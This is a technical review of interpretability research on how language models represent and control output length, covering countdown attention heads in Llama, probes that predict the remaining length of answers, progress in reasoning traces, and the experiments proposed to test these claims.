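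Another head they studied shows that a clear pattern in the queries and keys can describe only part of what a head does. Each of 185 test sentences said that five cities were in one country, though one was actually in another. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the misplaced city than to any of the other cities. With averages subtracted, the country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and almost zero with those of the rest. Yet many of the texts where this head was most active didn't clearly fit the pattern, and some weren't about places.

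The evidence from centred queries and keys in Llama likewise supports the claim that the countdown heads match positions with lengths, but not the claim that they do nothing else. Luger and colleagues begin with the token pairs with the highest attention-output norm, which would also be a natural way to survey heads 24, 28 and 30.

### Changing the heads themselves

The main gap in the evidence is that the published interventions change the tokens where the length is stored, not the heads that read it. The interventions show that Llama uses the length stored at "-word" and at the closing delimiters. These three heads are the obvious candidates for reading it, since layer 18 is the last to use the length at "-word" and the heads carry large, well-timed outputs from there. But Dunefsky and colleagues did not switch the heads off or replace their outputs, so it is unclear how much of the effect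 depends on these heads.

An experiment on rhyme in another model shows how to test this and why it may be necessary to test several heads at once. When Gemma-3-27B writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it stores information about the rhyme at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers replaced the output of each head at the line break, one at a time, with its output from a prompt with a different rhyme. No single head in layers 27 to 45 had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much they attended from the line break to the last word of the first line and replaced the top five together. This reproduced about three quarters of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at the best layer.

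In Llama, researchers could run the model on a 10-word prompt and replace the outputs of all three countdown heads with those from a 14-word prompt at matching positions. If the heads carry most of the information about where the sentence ends, the sentence should run longer. As a control, researchers could replace three other heads in layer 18. The five remaining heads in the same group would make an especially strict control because they share keys and values with the countdown heads.

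Removing the heads completely would test something different. If the model still stopped at the target length, another part of the network might have taken over. If it produced broken sentences of every length, the heads might be needed for writing in general. The experiment would therefore need to measure both length errors and text quality.

### When reuse is evidence of a shared mechanism

Dunefsky and colleagues call the countdown heads a general mechanism because the heads appear to take part in so many tasks. Other research suggests that taking part in several tasks is common and doesn't tell us much by itself. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and feed-forward networks that mattered most for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

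Removing the components selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for the other tasks did on average. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points. The two methods' selections for the same task overlapped less than the first method's selections for two different tasks.

Li and Subramani found that most of the components the tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B were feed-forward networks. The few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles. For instance, a head that attended to punctuation could appear in base64, DNA and table tasks without tracking length in any of them.

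The countdown heads are less open to this objection because their keys vary with the target length, their queries vary with the position, and their response grows as the position and target length get closer. A head that only attended to delimiters would not produce this pattern. A useful control would be a list of delimited strings with random lengths. The closing delimiters would remain but would no longer predict where the current string ends, so a countdown should weaken or disappear.

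### How far the comparison with Haiku goes

Dunefsky and colleagues also argue that different models share the mechanism, because Llama's countdown heads resemble the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the two sets of heads compare different quantities.

| | Boundary heads in Haiku | Countdown heads in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Breaking lines at a fixed width | Ending sentences and strings at a target length |
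| What the queries encode | Characters since the last line break | Position in the sentence or string |
| Where the target is stored | The last line break | "-word" or the closing delimiters |
| Number of heads | Usually about three in a layer, in several layers | Three in layer 18 |
| Preferred distances | Differ between heads | Similar in two heads, slightly earlier in the third |
| Main interventions | Changing the current count and the estimate of remaining distance | Changing the stored target length |

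Part of this resemblance follows from how attention works. For a head to respond when a count nears a target, queries for that count have to align with keys for that target. Two models could therefore arrive at the same arrangement because a head has few other ways to detect that the count is near the target.

The ringing is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since packing many values into a few dimensions can be enough to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues point to similar rippled curves in representations of colours, dates and years, and in GPT-2's learned position vectors, none of which involve a countdown.

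The division of work between several heads is more informative, because attention doesn't require it. In Haiku, heads with different preferred distances combine to locate the end of the line more precisely. Llama's head 28 also responds earlier than heads 24 and 30, but those two have similar preferences, so the division is less clear. Dunefsky and colleagues selected the heads by the size and timing of their output before examining their geometry, which makes the resemblance more convincing than if they had searched for heads with the right geometry.

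Two models are still a small sample for a general claim about models, and Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies. The count curves T-Tech found in Llama-3.1-8B and other open models show only an elapsed count, which is one of the two quantities a countdown requires. GPT-2's curve was much weaker, so older or smaller models may lack the mechanism.

The most direct test in either model would be to change the comparison. Llama is convenient for this because its three countdown heads share a key. Researchers could replace the key at "-word" for a target of 10 with the key for a target of 14, and leave the value unchanged. If the heads work as described, all three should respond later in the sentence, and the model should end the sentence later.

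## What models encode about the remaining length of a free answer

A countdown head compares the current position with a target length, but most requests don't specify a length. If a user asks why the sky is blue, the answer ends whenever the model generates the end-of-sequence token. Researchers can still predict the length of such answers from a model's activations, often well before the end. It is much less clear whether this information affects when the model stops.

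### Length prediction for scheduling

Engineers who run language models on servers were the first to need these predictions, because a server handles many requests at once and short ones finish sooner if they don't wait behind long ones. Merzouk and colleagues trace the work back to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who had the model output a prediction of its answer's length. Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a small separate model to predict the length from the prompt. Shahout and colleagues (2024) instead used the main model's intermediate layers and updated the estimate as the answer grew. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of remaining tokens at every position, using nonlinear probes on answers to 1,000 prompts.

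Newer systems reuse computations the server already performs. *LEAP* (2026) estimates the answer's length from the main model's activations after the prompt has been processed. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the draft decoder, a small network that proposes tokens for the main model to check. Its predictions cut the 99th-percentile delay for short requests by 34.8%.

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that if a model can determine when to stop, its activations must contain signals about the eventual length. This doesn't quite follow, because stopping only requires a probability that the next token is the end token. If this probability were 1% after every sentence, the answer would run for about 100 more sentences on average, however long it already was, and nothing in the model would distinguish an answer about to end from one that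 wasn't.

Chance also limits how accurately an answer's length can be predicted, so *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) predicts a range of lengths with their probabilities instead of a single number. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) adds that the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a heavy tail, meaning a few answers are far longer than the rest.

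### What the prompt already reveals

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used probes to predict answer length from activations at the end of the prompt. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. The predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. The middle layers were the most informative. The models' own estimates of their answer lengths in tokens were much worse than the probes' predictions. The study left open whether the models use this information.

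Unlike Dong and colleagues, whose probes had a hidden layer, Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes and compared them with simpler predictors. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. Two were synthetic tasks, counting up to a given number and counting down from a given number, and the other five were school maths, competition maths, multiple-choice questions, long reasoning problems and trivia. They didn't run Mistral on trivia, which leaves 20 combinations of model and dataset.

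Their first probe predicts the total length $T$ from the last token of the prompt. It did better than always guessing the dataset's median length in all 20 combinations. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from guessing the median.

For Llama on the school maths problems, the errors were:

- 58.7 tokens for the median
- 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and the words it contains
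- 42.3 for the probe

The regression achieves half of the probe's improvement without using the model. A long problem with many quantities usually needs a long solution, and a probe can detect the same cues in the activations. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because repeated answers to the same problem vary in length.

In the counting tasks, length information may be a by-product of predicting the next token. The number in the prompt fixes the length in both tasks, but Llama's prompt-end error was 5.3 tokens for counting down and 29.7 for counting up. This is probably because a model about to count down from 250 has to write "250" next, so its last activation already encodes that number, whereas a model about to count up starts with "0" whatever the length.

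### Updating the estimate during the answer

The second probe predicts the number of tokens remaining, $r_t = T - t$, at every token of the answer. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a countdown that starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token written. The table gives the results for Llama on school maths.

| Predictor | What it uses | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|---|
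| Constant | The median remaining count in the dataset | 70.2 |
| Exact countdown | The prompt-end estimate and the number of tokens written | 44.0 |
| Per-token probe | The activations at the current token | 36.6 |

A control probe of the same kind, trained on shuffled targets, had an error of about 67 tokens, compared with 34.5 for a probe trained on unshuffled targets in the same run.

If the activations contained only a fixed plan and the current position, the per-token probe should do no better than the countdown. The probe was better by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations, about equal in two and worse in five. So in most cases the text written so far seems to add information about how much is left.

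Two other factors could explain part of the gain. The prompt-end probe trains on one example per answer, or about 7,500 examples for some 135,000 probe weights in Llama's case, while the per-token probe trains on every token of the same answers. The per-token probe can also use closing phrases such as "The final answer is", which make the remaining length easy to predict at the last few tokens. The published errors are averages over all positions, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the last sentence.

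The results also exclude answers that reached the 1,024-token limit. This removed under 1% of Llama's answers on school maths but 31–37.5% on the long reasoning problems, so the results for those problems cover only the shorter answers.

### Transfer between datasets

If a model represents the remaining length the same way everywhere, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the probe had a lower error than the best constant guess for the new dataset.

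| Training data | Test data | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Any other dataset | 29 of 44 |
| Counting | Any other dataset | 2 of 28 |
| Natural language | Counting only | 10 of 18 |
| Counting | Natural language only | 0 of 22 |

A probe trained on counting may rely on any direction related to the number in the prompt, and such a direction means little in other texts. Training on natural language forces the probe to find something more general.

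Comparing against a constant guess makes the transfer from natural language to counting look like stronger evidence than it is, because a constant guess ignores even how many tokens the model has already written. In Llama and Olmo, the counting answer lengths are spread evenly up to about 600 tokens. After $t$ tokens, the remaining count is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $600 - t$. The best guess from position alone is the midpoint, which is off by $(600 - t)/4$ on average. Averaged over all positions, the error is 100 tokens.

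A constant guess has an error of about 118 tokens. The best natural-language probe had an error of 100.4 tokens across both counting tasks and both models. Probes trained on the counting tasks had errors of about 4 tokens for counting down and 29 to 35 for counting up. The successful transfers could therefore come from the elapsed count alone.

Transfer between natural-language datasets looks more promising. A Llama probe trained on the long reasoning problems had an error of 133 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 172 for a constant prediction and 122 for a probe trained on the multiple-choice questions themselves. A baseline that uses only position would show how much of this transfer is also due to the number of tokens already generated.

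Probes also transfer poorly between the two counting tasks. In Llama, a probe trained on counting down had an error of 184 tokens on counting up, much worse than the constant guess. When a model counts down, the last number it wrote is close to the remaining length, so a probe that learns to read this number will be wrong when the model counts up.

### The jump at "Wait"

The per-token probe's estimate can rise when the answer changes course, even though the exact countdown of remaining tokens can only fall. Models that reason in writing often write "Wait" before reconsidering a step. Merzouk and colleagues found 55 "Wait" tokens in 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to school maths problems. They chose Qwen3-4B because Llama never wrote "Wait" on the same problems.

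The predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average at "Wait" and rose in 95% of cases. It fell by 0.7 tokens at other tokens from similar positions in answers with similar probe errors. "Wait" had the largest average increase among 7,938 kinds of token.

This is consistent with the model increasing its estimate of the remaining length, but the word itself could also explain it. "Wait" usually comes well before the end of an answer, so a probe trained to minimise its error will learn to predict a long remainder at that word. The probe's input includes the embedding layer, from which it can identify the token directly. It could therefore add about 70 tokens to its prediction at every "Wait", even if the rest of the network represented nothing about the remaining length.

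The increase lasts for several tokens, which the embedding of "Wait" alone can't explain. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 at "Wait" and was still 271 six tokens later, at "right". However, later tokens can attend to "Wait", so their activations may only record that the word occurred recently. About 800 tokens remained in this example, so the estimate moved in the right direction but was far too low.

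A better test would insert "Wait" both into answers where the model then corrects a mistake and into answers where it confirms the result in a few words. If the estimate reflects the work ahead, it should rise more in the first group. Researchers could also look for the increase just before "Wait", when the model has found the problem but hasn't yet written the word.

### Steering the length of an answer

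Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects length. They took the part of the probe that reads layer 24 of Llama, rescaled it to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token. Here is what happened on the 1,319 school maths problems:

| Multiple added | Average answer length in tokens | Answers reaching the 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|
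| −8 | 155 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 213 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 283 | 2.1% |

The text remained fairly likely under the unsteered model over this range, but the researchers didn't check whether the answers were still correct. The method worked much less well in earlier layers. Adding a multiple of 4 at layer 8 shortened the answers instead of lengthening them, and at layer 16 it made 67% of them reach the length limit. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing these results, and they didn't test random directions of the same size.

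Even with that control, a change in length wouldn't show that the model was counting down, because a direction that makes the model explain each step more fully would also produce longer answers. If the model is counting down and researchers raise the represented count by 50 at one token, the answer should end about 50 tokens later.

### Elapsed count in the second layer

Moon and colleagues' probes predict how many tokens of a summary the model has written. At the eighth token, that count is 8 for both a 10-token summary and a 40-token summary, although one has 2 tokens left and the other has 32. The probes' high scores in the second layer therefore don't show that the model encodes how many tokens are left.

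Consistent with this, giving the model more detail about the target length did not generally raise the score of a probe that used the whole attention output. That would be expected if the probe relied on position, which can be determined without a target length.

Their results from scaling single units, the individual entries of the attention output, are harder to interpret. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the best unit predicted the generation step with an $R^2$ of only 0.38 when the prompt described the length in most detail, and 0.11 or 0.14 otherwise, so the count is spread over many units. Scaling the best units affected the length of translations and stories as well as summaries, but the method failed in models with grouped-query attention unless the researchers fine-tuned the models first.

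Multiplying ten units by −10 should have lengthened the summaries, but one came out as "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy.", which counts as a single word. When the model has stopped writing normal words, a change in word count is weak evidence that the length signal changed.

A count of the tokens generated so far could still influence when a free answer ends. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that models trained to produce an end token seemed to track their stopping conditions roughly by absolute position, which made them fail on longer sequences. A model might similarly learn that answers of a certain kind rarely exceed 300 tokens, and become more likely to stop around that length without estimating how much was left.

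### Progress through a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long working section, or trace, before they answer. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict the fraction of the trace already written, using two DeepSeek-R1 models on maths problems. The probe's predictions rose through the trace but often dropped when the model began to check its solution by another method. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" lowered the predicted progress, while "right" and "so" raised it. This matches the jump that Merzouk and colleagues found, and it is open to the same objection about individual words.

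A model halfway through its trace could have 100 or 5,000 tokens left, so progress alone doesn't determine the remaining length. We also need the number of tokens already written. If $p$ is the fraction completed after $t$ tokens, the remaining count is $t(1-p)/p$. With 100 tokens written, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the remaining count from 100 to 150.

Eisenstadt and colleagues then added the probe's direction $\theta$ to the model's final activation, and the traces got shorter. With a limit of 512 tokens, the larger model's correct answers on 420 competition maths problems rose from 36 to 100. With a limit of 2,048 tokens they rose only from 278 to 284, so most of the gain at 512 came from finishing within the limit.

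They conclude that the direction is an active control signal in the model's computation. The experiment can't show this, because they made the change after all the attention layers. Only the output matrix $W_U$, which gives each possible next token a score, comes after that point. Ignoring normalisation, the scores become

$$W_U(h + \alpha\theta) = W_U h + \alpha W_U\theta$$

The intervention adds the same term at every position, so it gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the model's progress. In one example, the original trace kept returning to "Wait" and passed 2,048 tokens, while the steered one finished in 806. Making hesitant words less likely could shorten the trace like this without any progress signal.

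In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the current part. The best probe for each of three models was right 30–36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any used in training, the best scores fell to 14–25%.

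They also tested a baseline that divides the current position by the average trace length. On one model's traces, the baseline's error was 18.5 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the best probe. Much of the apparent progress signal could therefore come from position and typical length, as in the transfer tests.

### Countdown or completeness

These results might mean that the model encodes a number that falls by about one per token, and stops writing when that number reaches zero. Or the model might encode how complete the content is, from which a probe can roughly estimate the number of tokens left.

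There is good evidence for a countdown in small recurrent networks. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained such networks to copy a sequence a requested number of times and then stop. Their activations depended on the number of tokens left, whatever the original request. When Dräger changed this represented count, the network stopped one copy early and still wrote the shortened sequence correctly in 94.4% of new cases. But these networks have no attention heads, and the task sets an exact length. No one has shown a comparable result for free answers from a transformer.

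*ROM* (2026) gives some support to the second reading. It marks the end of the first correct solution in Qwen3-8B's maths traces and trains a probe to distinguish tokens before that point from those after it. The probe had an AUC of 0.93, while a classifier that used only position did no better than chance. The activations therefore contain information beyond position about whether the problem is solved.

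However, a model doesn't necessarily stop once its answer is settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of all reasoning tokens came after the model's predicted answer had stopped changing. An internal signal of completeness would have to reflect checking and presenting the answer as well as finding it.

The randomness of generation also fits an estimate of the remaining length better than an exact count. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues stopped traces partway and let each model continue eight times from the same point. The fraction completed at that point varied between continuations by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, because the final lengths differed. A model can't encode the exact remaining length while later random choices still affect it, but it could encode an estimate and revise it.

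Some language models do settle the length first. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a diffusion model, which drafts all positions at once and revises them in several steps. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted with near certainty after the first step that every position beyond 55 would be empty. The final answer had 50 tokens. Unlike a model that writes one token at a time, a diffusion model needs an early guess about length because it has to assign something to every position from the start.

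For free answers, the evidence favours a rough estimate of remaining length, based on content, elapsed position and typical answer length, rather than an exact countdown. It's also possible that only the probe, not the model, combines these cues into one quantity.

### Which heads are involved

None of these studies ties a particular attention head to the remaining length of a free answer. Merzouk and colleagues didn't measure what individual heads contribute, but they trained a separate probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The probes' error dropped mostly across the middle third of the network and levelled off in the upper third. The probe on the embedding layer did much worse, so most of the signal doesn't come from the current token alone.

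The closest result for attention heads concerns the overall length of reasoning. *ThinkEdit* (2025) identifies the 2% of heads whose output aligns most with a direction associated with short reasoning, and removes that direction from their output matrices to make overly short reasoning less common. These heads could promote short reasoning equally at every token, so the result doesn't show that any of them tracks how much reasoning is left.

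The three countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct are natural candidates for encoding the remaining length of a free answer, but the published examples of their layer's response to ordinary text all use text of fairly predictable length. Researchers could record the heads' attention-output norms over many free answers and check whether the norms are larger at the end of the final paragraph than at the ends of earlier ones.
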